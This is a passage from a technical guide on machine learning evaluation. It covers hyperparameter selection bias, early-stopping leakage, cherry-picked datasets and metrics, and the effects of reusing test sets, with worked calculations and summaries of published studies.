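|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2018 and 2019 | 2015 to 2019 | 2020 |
| 2 | 2018 to 2020 | 2015 to 2020 | 2021 |
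| 3 | 2018 to 2021 | 2015 to 2021 | 2022 |

To compare settings in round 1, the modeller predicts 2018 with models trained on 2015 to 2017, and 2019 with models trained on 2015 to 2018. Each boundary between training and prediction periods needs the usual purge. The test period for round 1 is 2020. Round 2 can use 2020 to help choose settings because that year is already past by 2021. The combined scores for 2020 to 2022 show how well a modeller would have done by retuning every January.

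A version that needs less computation tunes once on an early period and then freezes the settings. *KellyBoost* does this, and its results suggest that a selection score may be a poor guide to later performance. A joint search over features and settings roughly doubled the selection score of each of five methods on data up to 2012. From 2013 to 2026, three of the methods did better than they had with hand-picked features, and two did worse. Average growth per 20 trading days rose from 0.38% to 0.82% in the largest gain and fell from 0.49% to 0.20% in the largest loss. With only 163 monthly decisions, much of this could be chance. Markets may also have changed after 2012, so selection bias is not the only possible reason for the weak link.

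### When a single validation set is enough

Nested cross-validation is unnecessary when there are enough data for separate validation and test sets. The formula for the best of K can help show whether a validation set is large enough. With 50,000 validation cases, 50 candidates and an accuracy of 80%, the winner's validation score overstates its true accuracy by at most about 0.4 points on average, so luck can have little influence on the choice. If the modeller fixed every setting in advance, there is no selection to correct for, and Baygin and colleagues say that nested cross-validation may add little to a single large, untouched test set.

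Nested cross-validation may also be unnecessary if the only aim is to choose an algorithm. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared ordinary and nested cross-validation for 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation generally picked an algorithm of practically the same quality, provided that the algorithms had few hyperparameters, but the score of the algorithm it picked was still biased. The condition about hyperparameters fits Cawley and Talbot's earlier finding that a biased comparison favours the methods most prone to overfitting in selection, since such methods tend to have many hyperparameters.

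Nesting matters most for small datasets. The simulations in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* used random data. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave results at the level of guessing for every sample size, and only methods that pooled training and test data were too optimistic.

### Choices that rarely count as tuning

K should include every alternative that the modeller would have reported if it had scored best, though few papers count this way. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats decisions about preparing the data as hyperparameters too, so combining three ways to fill in missing values with four ways to scale the features gives twelve candidates, even if the model's settings never change. Choosing when to stop training also means choosing among checkpoints. The same formula applies to trading rules compared by their Sharpe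 ratios.

**Random seeds.** Rerunning a model with new seeds and keeping the best run means choosing among candidates that differ mostly by luck, as Roth's seed experiments illustrate. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight seeds of one image classifier on 64 shared test cases. The highest score was 0.8 points above the true accuracy of the most accurate seed. The study treats accuracy on the full set of 997 images as the true accuracy. The seeds differed somewhat on that measure, but it also contains noise. It is safer to fix the number of seeds in advance and report the mean and spread, or to average the models' predictions and score the combined model.

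Many classifiers output a probability, which the modeller turns into a yes or no with a cutoff. Choosing the cutoff that gives the best test accuracy inflates that accuracy. Suppose a model ranks 50 positive and 50 negative cases at random. With the best cutoff for those 100 cases, its expected accuracy is 55.8%. With 500 cases of each kind, it is 51.9%. Neighbouring cutoffs give nearly the same predictions, so the inflation is much smaller than from choosing the best of 100 independent models. Choosing the cutoff on validation data keeps it from inflating the test accuracy. The AUC avoids the problem because it does not use a cutoff.

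Choosing the main metric after seeing the results can make a model look better than it is. A model that is no better than its rivals overall may still lead on one of accuracy, F1, AUC or log loss, and a modeller who computes all four can headline the most flattering one. Naming the main metric before seeing any results prevents this, and the others can still be reported beside it.

**Datasets.** *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 benchmark datasets, then looked for subsets of the datasets that would make each method look good.

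| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Forecasting papers typically use three to six datasets. In one comparison of 13 methods, six could look best depending on which four datasets were used. One of the six was Informer, a neural network for long forecasts, whose rank varied widely from one dataset to another. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced by about 40% the risk of naming the wrong method as best.

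These figures show what someone could achieve by searching all 715 possible sets of four datasets, not that researchers do this. Four unusual datasets chosen in good faith can mislead in the same way. New test cases from the same four datasets would not expose the problem, because a method that suits those datasets would probably do well on the new cases too. The remedy is to test on datasets chosen before seeing any results, preferably a complete published collection, and to report the results on all of them.

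## Deciding when to stop training

Neural networks and boosted trees learn in many small steps, and choosing the number of steps can also inflate a score. A neural network usually makes repeated passes over the training set, called epochs, while a boosting program adds one tree per round. If training ends too soon, the model misses lasting patterns, and if it continues too long, the model may overfit. Each copy of the model saved during training, called a checkpoint, is a candidate, so choosing when to stop means choosing among many similar models, even when the software chooses automatically.

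### The early-stopping rule

Early stopping bases this choice on held-out data. The usual version has a setting called patience, p, which is how many rounds the program waits for an improvement:

1. Train for one round (an epoch or a tree).
2. Score the current model on the held-out data.
3. If the score beats every earlier one, save a checkpoint.
4. Repeat until p rounds in a row have brought no new best, or until a preset maximum.
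5. Return the saved checkpoint, not the latest model.

Suppose p is 3 and the held-out accuracy after each of the first six rounds is 70, 74, 76, 75, 76 and 75%. A tie does not count as an improvement, so training stops after round 6 and the program returns the checkpoint from round 3, even if round 7 would have reached 79%.

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compares early stopping with post-hoc selection, which trains for the maximum number of epochs and then picks the best checkpoint. Post-hoc selection compares every checkpoint but always uses the full computing time.

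A run of 200 epochs gives 200 checkpoints to choose from, but consecutive checkpoints have nearly the same parameters and make nearly the same mistakes. Picking the best one therefore benefits less from luck than picking the best of 200 unrelated models would. This probably explains why stopping on the test set added only 0.008 to the AUC in Roth's experiments, less than picking the best of ten seeds did.

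### How stopping inflates a score

The most obvious error is to use the test set as the held-out data in step 2 and then report the returned checkpoint's test score. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether machine learning results can be verified, lists this among common bad practices, giving the example of unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a model must adjust to a new kind of data without using its labels. Researchers often decide when to stop training by the score on the new data, which requires those labels.

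Some modellers instead train to the end, record the test score after every epoch and report the highest. This uses the test labels to choose which checkpoint to report, even though the test set did not affect training. If they pick the best epoch separately for each metric, there may be no single checkpoint that achieves all the reported scores.

It is correct to use a validation set to decide when to stop training, but the best validation score is then too high to report as the result. *Application of Graph Neural Networks and graph descriptors for graph classification* (2022) notes that the published results for GIN, a neural network for graphs such as molecules, came only from ten-fold validation, with no test set.

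In cross-validation, it is easy to use the same fold for early stopping and scoring, because early stopping needs held-out data and the test fold is already available. An example in XGBoost's official guide *Using the Scikit-Learn Estimator Interface* passes each test fold to the training function for early stopping, then computes accuracy on that fold. XGBoost automatically predicts with the round that performed best on the fold, so the test labels influence the score. The guide offers the code as a starting point for experiments, but using it to report performance will tend to give optimistic results.

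The correction is to take the stopping data from the training part of each fold:

```python
for train, test in outer.split(X, y):
    fit, stop = train_test_split(train, test_size=0.2, stratify=y[train])
    model = xgb.XGBClassifier(n_estimators=2000, early_stopping_rounds=50)
    model.fit(X[fit], y[fit], eval_set=[(X[stop], y[stop])])
    scores.append(model.score(X[test], y[test]))
```

This version splits the rows at random, so it suits unordered, unrelated rows.

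*Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) measured how the choice of stopping point affects results in research on recognising brief, involuntary facial expressions. Eight papers with public code had probably used test data to decide when to stop training. The study reran the methods with a fixed number of epochs, with stopping based on the test data, and with stopping based on validation data, which was a fifth of the remaining data. Stopping on the test data could inflate the results substantially, while stopping on the validation data made almost no difference compared with a fixed number of epochs.

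The stopping data can also overlap with other data, which *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) lists as a form of leakage. If the stopping set contains copies of test rows, the test labels influence which checkpoint is chosen. If it contains copies of training rows, the loss on it keeps falling as the model memorises those rows, so training runs too long. This makes the model worse but does not inflate its score on a clean test set.

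With dated records, the last labels in the stopping period can extend into the test period, so the modeller has to purge those rows too. Using data from after the test period to decide when to stop is also wrong when the aim is to estimate live performance, because nobody could have chosen that checkpoint at the time.

### A worked example

Suppose a modeller scores every checkpoint on 500 test cases and reports the best. Over the part of the run where the scores have levelled off, the checkpoints behave like five distinct models. Any two of them differ in correctness on 4% of the cases, meaning that one is right and the other wrong on 20 of the 500. By the formula for the best of K models with shared test cases, the expected excess is

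√(0.04 / (2 × 500)) × 1.16 = 0.0063 × 1.16 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 percentage points. The factor 1.16 is the expected maximum of five standard normal draws.

The excess is larger if the modeller uses five-fold cross-validation and stops separately on each test fold. Each stopping point then depends on only 100 cases, and averaging the five scores does not remove the bias, because each score is too high on average. The table shows the expected excess in percentage points.

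| Distinct checkpoints | One choice on 500 cases | Separate choices on five folds of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The figures for 100 cases are rough because only about four cases separate any two checkpoints. This calculation may help explain the large bias in the micro-expression study if its test folds were small.

The calculation assumes that all checkpoints have the same true accuracy, that every pair has equally correlated errors, and that the errors are roughly normal. Real training runs violate the first two assumptions. Early checkpoints are usually worse than later ones, so they have little chance of being selected. Neighbouring checkpoints are also more alike than distant ones, so 50 epochs might be equivalent to only five distinct models. There is no simple way to find that number exactly, but the table gives an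 upper limit on the expected excess. If no two of 50 equally accurate checkpoints disagree on more than 4% of the cases, the expected excess on 500 cases is at most about 1.4 points under the normal approximation.

### Real gains from stopping at the right time

Early stopping can improve a model as well as inflate its score. Suppose the final checkpoint has a true accuracy of 80%, and an earlier one has a true accuracy of 82% but scores 82.7% on the test set used to select it. Two points of the apparent 2.7-point gain are real, and the other 0.7 are luck. Stopping on a validation set can capture most of the real gain, and scoring the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set avoids counting the luck as improvement.

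*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) shows that the real gain from early stopping can be large. The paper studies adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the error on altered images reached a low of 43.2% during training but averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs.

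The 43.2% figure may be slightly too low because the checkpoint was chosen on the test set. A separate experiment with another network used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set would have lowered the reported error by only 0.2 percentage points in that run.

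Early stopping can still distort a comparison between methods if only some of them benefit from it. Researchers had regarded TRADES, a newer form of adversarial training, as a substantial improvement on the standard method, with a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied on choosing the checkpoint with the best test score. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error was 50.6%. When they chose the standard method's checkpoint the same way, its error was 42.3%, slightly lower than TRADES's published error. Any comparison should therefore use the same stopping rule for every method, and that rule should not use the test set.

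### Epochs chosen on test data in recommender research

Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, identified 26 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 on neural networks that recommend items such as films to users. They could reproduce the experimental setup of 12. When they checked the published code, they found that the original researchers had made this error in seven of the 12, either by choosing the number of epochs on the test data or by reporting the best test values from across the epochs.

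The fault was rarely visible in the papers, which usually did not mention the number of epochs or the stopping rule. The code for one method, NeuRec, could take its best results on different metrics from different epochs. The code for another, DMF, also drew a new random set of test items in each epoch. This probably inflates the best score further, as a new random split for each candidate setting does.

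Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reran the 12 methods, using validation data to choose the number of epochs, and compared them with simpler methods they had carefully tuned. The simpler methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked, could outperform 11 of the 12. The exception, Mult-VAE, was clearly better than the simpler methods on only one dataset.

Neural Collaborative Filtering, one of the seven methods with the epoch fault, was used as a baseline in many later papers. In its original evaluation, it had beaten every rival on two datasets. The new test measured how often the film a user watched last appeared in the top ten of 101 candidates. It did so for 70.9% of users with the neural method and 71.6% with SLIM, an older linear model.

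However, choosing epochs on test data was probably not the main reason that the claimed gains disappeared. Simple methods also outperformed those proposed in four of the five papers in which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reported no such fault. They considered it a bigger problem that researchers had tuned their own methods thoroughly but not the rival methods. The new experiments changed both the stopping rule and the rivals, so they do not show how much of the loss came from each. A faulty evaluation also does not prove that a method is bad. DMF stayed well ahead of all the simpler methods on one of its four datasets after the correction, with a success rate of 78.2% compared with 73.5% for the next best.

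### How far validation data fall short of the best test score

Apicella and colleagues measured how much a modeller appears to lose by choosing a checkpoint on validation data. They trained small neural networks on 26 tabular datasets for 20,000 epochs each, and a larger network on two image collections. For each run, they took the best test score from any epoch and calculated

(best test score − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score.

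They compared choosing by the metric of interest with choosing by the loss, and post-hoc selection with a patience of 20 epochs. The table shows results for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Macro-F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores. The figures are 95th percentiles, so 95% of runs had a gap no larger than the one shown.

| Data and metric | Post-hoc, by metric | Post-hoc, by loss | Patience, by metric | Patience, by loss |
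|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 10.4% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 17.1% | 31.2% | 43.4% | 33.5% |
| Images, accuracy | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% | 18.3% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% |

When every checkpoint was available, choosing by the metric of interest worked better than choosing by the loss. On tabular data, this advantage disappeared when the same score was also used to decide when to stop, probably because accuracy changes in steps. The smallest datasets left about 135 validation cases, so one case changed accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy could easily stay level for 20 epochs while the loss was still falling. A patience of 20 is also short for a run of up to 20,000 epochs. The most extreme result was for image networks trained with a different loss. The 95th percentile for macro-F1 rose from 3.7% with post-hoc selection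 to 97.2% with patience, so some of those runs must have stopped before learning much.

The best test score is the highest of many noisy scores, so these gaps don't by themselves show that validation data are a poor guide or that the best test score is closer to the model's real ability. In the worked example, all the checkpoints are equally accurate, so choosing one over another loses no accuracy, yet the best test score would still exceed the average by 0.7 points. The study's smallest datasets had about 100 test cases per fold and 20,000 checkpoints to choose from, so luck could account for a noticeable part of their gaps.

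The rest of the gap is a real loss, but reporting the best test score does not recover it, because a modeller who deploys the checkpoint chosen on validation data gets that checkpoint's performance. Apicella and colleagues use the best test score only for retrospective comparison, never to select a model. When the real loss is large, the modeller can increase the patience, use more validation data or use post-hoc selection.

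### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a **separate stopping set**, a part of the training data held out for deciding when to stop, as in the corrected code above. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019) does this inside ten-fold cross-validation. After choosing the settings for a fold, it trains three networks, each with a different random 10% of the training data held out for stopping, and averages their scores on the test fold. Averaging reduces the effect of unlucky initial weights. The test fold is not used to choose the settings or the stopping point.

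Holding out rows to decide when to stop leaves fewer for the model to learn from. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017) describe the trade-off in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*. A small stopping set gives noisy scores and may end training at the wrong time, while a large one leaves less data for training.

When training stops separately in each fold, the folds will usually keep different numbers of epochs or trees. This is not a problem if each number comes from the training part of its fold, just as settings can differ between folds in nested cross-validation. However, the XGBoost guide and the micro-expression study both treat these differences as a reason not to combine early stopping with cross-validation.

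A modeller can use early stopping only to find the number of rounds, then train a new model for that many rounds on all the training data, including the rows held out for validation. The Python library julearn has a version of XGBoost that does this automatically. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues took the same approach, checking the validation score every five epochs, stopping after five checks in a row without an improvement, and then refitting the model on the training and validation data together. With several inner folds, the modeller can take the median of the best number of rounds from each fold, which is less sensitive to one odd fold.

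The best number of training rounds for part of the data may not be the best when the model is refitted on all of it. A larger training set means more updates in each epoch, and the model usually takes longer to overfit. Refitting on all the data also leaves no held-out data to show whether the run went wrong. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) notes that runs with different seeds may converge at different rates, so a number of rounds that suited one run may not suit the next.

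The modeller can also set the number of epochs in advance. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, which compares models that predict, for example, whether and when a patient will die of cancer or of another cause. They trained their neural networks for 300 epochs, so they used the inner validation folds only to choose settings.

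Using separate validation sets to stop training and to rank settings avoids a bias in tuning. If the same set is used for both, each setting's score is already its best from many epochs. A setting whose scores vary more between epochs is more likely to get a high score by chance, and may win for that reason.

Sierra and colleagues compared early stopping with a fixed training budget on data from 1,936 breast cancer patients. The fixed budget generally gave better predictions, although one of the two networks did slightly better on one measure with early stopping. They suggest that early stopping favoured settings that reduced each network's own loss over settings that did well on the measure they had chosen for comparing models. They tested only one dataset and one budget, so the result doesn't show that fixed budgets are better in general.

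A fixed budget can be badly wrong for some models. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, the best epochs for four time-series forecasting models were 1, 4, 9 and 40. A shared budget of 40 epochs would have suited only one of them. The modeller can tune the budget as a hyperparameter, but that again requires a validation set.

**Stopping without a validation set.** Mahsereci and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the training data. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes as that parameter changes. The gradient is an average over the training cases, so it has a standard error. Once the gradients are no larger than their standard errors, further training mostly follows noise. The rule is to stop when

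1 − (M/D) × Σ gₖ² / σₖ² > 0,

where M is the number of training cases, D the number of parameters, gₖ the average gradient for parameter k, and σₖ² the variance of that gradient between cases. If M is 10,000 and σₖ is 2, for example, the standard error is 2/√10,000, or 0.02. Training stops when the squared gradients, measured in squared standard errors, average less than 1.

Every row remains available for training, but estimating the variances adds about 25% to the computation for each gradient. The rule also treats the parameters as independent and assumes that they settle at similar speeds. Mahsereci and colleagues therefore apply it separately to groups of parameters in a neural network, and they describe their experiments as a proof of concept. The standard error also assumes independent rows. If dated rows have overlapping labels, the true standard error is probably larger than the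 estimate, and the rule would let training run too long.

### Stopping on the most recent data

When the stopping set comes between the training and test periods, the model never trains on the most recent data. A model tested on 2020, for example, might train on 2015 to 2018 and stop according to its score on 2019, with a purge at each boundary. The choice of checkpoint also depends on a single year, so if 2019 was unusually calm, the checkpoint may suit only calm markets.

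A stopping set drawn at random from 2015 to 2019 would cover more conditions, but its rows would have close neighbours in the training set. The stopping score could then keep rising as the model memorised the training data, so training would run too long. The 2020 test score would still measure the resulting model fairly, but the model would be worse than it needed to be.

A better option is to find the best number of rounds in several past years and then refit on all of them. The numbers in this example are invented:

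| Years used for training | Year used for stopping | Best number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | 2017 | 180 |
| 2015 to 2017 | 2018 | 60 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 2019 | 210 |

The median is 180, so the modeller trains a new model with 180 trees on 2015 to 2019, leaving out rows whose labels run into 2020. The modeller then scores it once on 2020. If the modeller had chosen the number of trees at the end of 2018 using only the latest year, the model would have had 60. The median limits the effect of one odd year, and the refit puts the most recent data back into training.

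This takes four training runs instead of one, and the early runs have much less data than the final model. The chosen number of trees may therefore be too low, especially if the best number rises steadily as the training period grows. A wide spread between years, as in this example, suggests that the stopping point is uncertain. The modeller can then compare different numbers of trees by their average score over all three stopping years, which may show that anything from 100 to 250 trees works about equally well. In a walk-forward evaluation, the modeller repeats this search before each test period, as with any other tuning.

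## Keeping the final test set untouched, and what to do once it has been used

Modellers usually score candidate models on the validation data many times before training stops, so only an untouched test set can give an unbiased score.

### The procedure

1. Set the test cases aside before anyone explores the data. A modeller who plots the whole dataset and sees defaults rise in the last year may add unemployment as a feature. The test outcomes have then influenced the model, although nobody has computed a test score.
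2. Restrict access. Ideally, a colleague or a server holds the test data and logs every use. Hiding only the labels gives less protection, because a modeller can still adapt a model to the test inputs.
3. Write down the model, the metric and the decision rule.
4. Rehearse the whole script on the validation set, so that a crash does not interrupt the real test.
5. Run the test once and report the score, whatever it is.

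For a bank that wants to replace its model of loan defaults, the written plan might read:

- **Model:** boosted trees with the settings saved on 1 March, trained on loans issued from 2015 to 2021.
- **Test set:** loans issued in 2023. The outcome is default within 12 months, so the plan leaves out loans from 2022, whose outcomes run into the test year.
- **Metric:** the share of loans classified correctly, with a cutoff fixed on validation data.
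- **Decision:** replace the current model if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy lies above zero. Otherwise keep it.

### How large the test set must be

The bank should also work out in advance whether its test set can detect a gain that matters. If both models score the same loans, the number of loans needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference in accuracy and d is the share of loans that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If d is 6% and a gain of one percentage point would justify the change, the bank needs 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.0001, or about 4,700 loans. Detecting half a point would take four times as many. With only 500 loans, the smallest gain that the test could reliably detect is about three points.

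If the bank tested the two models on different loans, and each model was about 80% accurate, it would need roughly 25,000 loans per model. All these figures assume independent cases.

### When each result influences the next attempt

The earlier formula for the best of K models assumes that the modeller fixed all K candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, people usually look at one score and then decide what to try next, which researchers call adaptive reuse. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compare the two cases in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For K models fixed in advance and n test cases, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log K / n). With adaptive choices, it can reach the order of √(K / n), which grows much faster with K.

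*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this can happen with an attack on a contest leaderboard. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each case. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answer should score about 61%, by a rough calculation, while the best single submission would score only about 52.6%. On new cases, both would be right half the time.

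An ordinary analysis that seems careful can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 random features unrelated to the labels. The analyst picked features that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those whose correlation in the held-out set had the same sign and was large enough. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out score was inflated because the held-out data had already been used to choose the features.

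### Two ways to reveal less about the test set

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which lets an analyst ask many questions of the same held-out data through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model or feature that the analyst submits, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
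3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

When the scores agree, the analyst learns little about the held-out data beyond their agreement. The noise hides the influence of any single case. With enough data, all the answers are probably close to the true values, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, but the number of questions that exceed the threshold must grow more slowly than the square of the number of held-out cases. In the experiment with random labels, the algorithm prevented the false result.

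However, the proof requires an enormous amount of data. Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions, fewer than ten of which reveal overfitting, and wants every answer to be accurate to within five percentage points with 95% probability. With the theorem's constants, this requires about 55 million held-out cases. Using a fresh test set for each question would require only about 166,000 cases in total, by a standard bound. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct application, and their experiment used much looser ones.

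The threshold in that experiment was four points, so an answer could be wrong by about that much, which is too imprecise to confirm the bank's one-point gain. A neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly would also exceed the threshold on nearly every question and soon use up the budget. In that case, a validation score could replace the training score, because the theorem allows any initial estimate.

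The Ladder is a simpler method, designed for contests. It announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of one percentage point, four submissions might produce these announcements:

| Submission | Accuracy on hidden cases | Announced score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
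| 2 | 80.4% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 81% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 81% |

Contestants cannot exploit small fluctuations because they never see them. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step, the announced best score differs from the true best by at most the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n hidden cases, however contestants choose their submissions. This guarantee does not cover the other submissions, and it is loose at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 hidden cases, the proof allows an error of more than 15 percentage points, even with the best step.

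Another version of the Ladder replaces the preset step with a required improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on judging photo quality and got almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm but not that it was needed. Contestants can weaken it by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

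Few practitioners use either method. Both work only if someone other than the modeller controls the test data, because a team with the file on its own computer can easily bypass them. Contest organisers can more simply keep a second hidden test set and score entries on it once, at the end. In practice, ordinary reuse of a test set has also been much less harmful than the worst case.

### What reuse has done in practice

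For almost a decade, researchers had compared models on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for both. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and rescored existing models on them.

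| Collection | New test images | Best original score, then its new score | Drop across models | Gain on new images per point gained on old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 98.4%, 95.5% | 3 to 15 points | 1.7 points |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 82.9%, 72.2% | 11 to 14 points | 1.1 points |

Recht and colleagues considered overfitting to a reused test set an unlikely explanation for these drops, although later papers often cite them as proof of it. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so if reuse had caused the drops, their gains over earlier models should have been smaller on the new images. The gains were larger, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

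The researchers suspected that the new images were slightly harder. To build the ImageNet set, they had asked several people whether each candidate image showed a given object, then chosen images so that the share of people who said yes matched the share for the original images. Average accuracy on this set was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they instead chose the images that most people had recognised, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels, so a small change in selection can account for the whole drop.

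Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. The larger gains on the harder images are also weaker evidence against overfitting than they may seem. A model that is already 98% accurate on the old images has little room to improve on them but more room on the harder ones, and this difference could hide some overfitting.

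Contests on Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions, avoid the problem of harder images. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which contestants can query throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private scores in 120 popular classification contests. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, most average differences were within two percentage points and roughly balanced around zero. Of the five contests with larger differences, one had a faulty split, and the others had small test sets or data from only seven people.

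There was some mild overfitting. Among the top 10% of submissions to one contest, the public score was about one point too high, despite a public test set of nearly 60,000 cases. In another contest, with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public cases, the top submissions scored slightly higher on the private set than on the public one. Nearly all the gaps between public and private scores were too small to matter, though they were often too large to be explained by chance under an idealised model of no overfitting, especially among the top submissions.

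These contests may make reuse look safer than it is elsewhere. Contestants know that only the private score counts, so they can lose a prize by overfitting to the public part. A researcher who reuses a test set and publishes the score has no such incentive to avoid overfitting. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) likewise found little overfitting to validation data in six forecasting contests, and suggests that contestants may have noticed they were overfitting when their leaderboard score fell.

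Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five datasets. For each type of model, they tried 30 random configurations and picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small language tasks. When they rescored the CIFAR-10 choices on the new images from Recht and colleagues, the difference was indistinguishable from noise.

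Tuning on the test set distorted comparisons more when only one model was tuned that way. When one model was tuned on the test set and the others on validation data, it overtook at least one of them in 18 of 40 cases. When all the models were tuned on the test set, only two of the 40 moved up, each past a nearly equal model, and the best model stayed first on every dataset. Fregonara and colleagues therefore argue that such comparisons can still be useful if researchers disclose the tuning. However, every model in the experiment had the same number of tuning attempts, and earlier results did not influence later configurations. In published comparisons, researchers often tune their own method more than the methods they compare it with, as in the recommender studies.

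### Why some test sets hold up better than others

Luck inflates the best score less when the test set is large and the models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. With 50,000 test images, even a bound that ignores this similarity gives a 95% probability that about 257,000 models fixed in advance will all score within one point of their true accuracy. Taking the similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

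People's habits may also limit overfitting to a reused test set. Blum and Hardt note that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Researchers also tend to try variations on methods that already work, rather than the random guesses that make the leaderboard attack succeed.

The table applies the formula for shared test cases to the best of 20 equally good models. The last two rows are invented examples.

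| Test set | Independent cases | Cases where only one of two models is right | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 15% | 0.2 points |
| Small medical dataset | 500 | 15% | 2.3 points |
| One year of daily market forecasts | 250 | 50% | 5.9 points |

Financial data lack both kinds of protection. A year has only about 250 trading days, and the results of two trading rules need not be similar, because the rules can take opposite positions. The real effects are also small. If a rule predicts the market's direction correctly on 52% of days, a test needs about 4,900 trading days, or 19 years, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. Markets may change in that time, and researchers cannot collect new data any faster.

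Roelofs and colleagues suggest, based on the Kaggle results, that 10,000 cases is a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation needs broader evidence. The figure comes from classification contests, most of them with randomly split data, so it does not apply to 10,000 overlapping daily returns.

### After the test set has been used

The modeller should first count the looks at the test set, meaning every time someone saw a test score, or examined the model's errors on test cases, and could have changed the model afterwards. Colleagues' looks count too, as do published results on the same test set that influenced the choice of method. The formula for the best of K gives a rough estimate of the inflation, but the inflation can be larger if modelling choices depended on earlier test results.

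Reshuffling the data and drawing a new test set does not produce an untouched one, because the modeller's choices already reflect all of those cases. Nested cross-validation can repeat an automated search, but not the decisions a person made after seeing the results. The used test set can still serve as validation data if a fresh test set replaces it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for this purpose. However, splitting 5,000 cases into two sets of 2,500 makes the smallest detectable difference about 1.4 times as large.

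When records are dated, the modeller usually has to wait for new outcomes to get a fresh test set. The modeller freezes the model, records the date, and scores the model on outcomes from a later period. The modeller should also score the old model on that period, because a lower score could mean that the new cases are harder, as with the new ImageNet images. If both models' scores drop by the same amount, the new model has kept its advantage.

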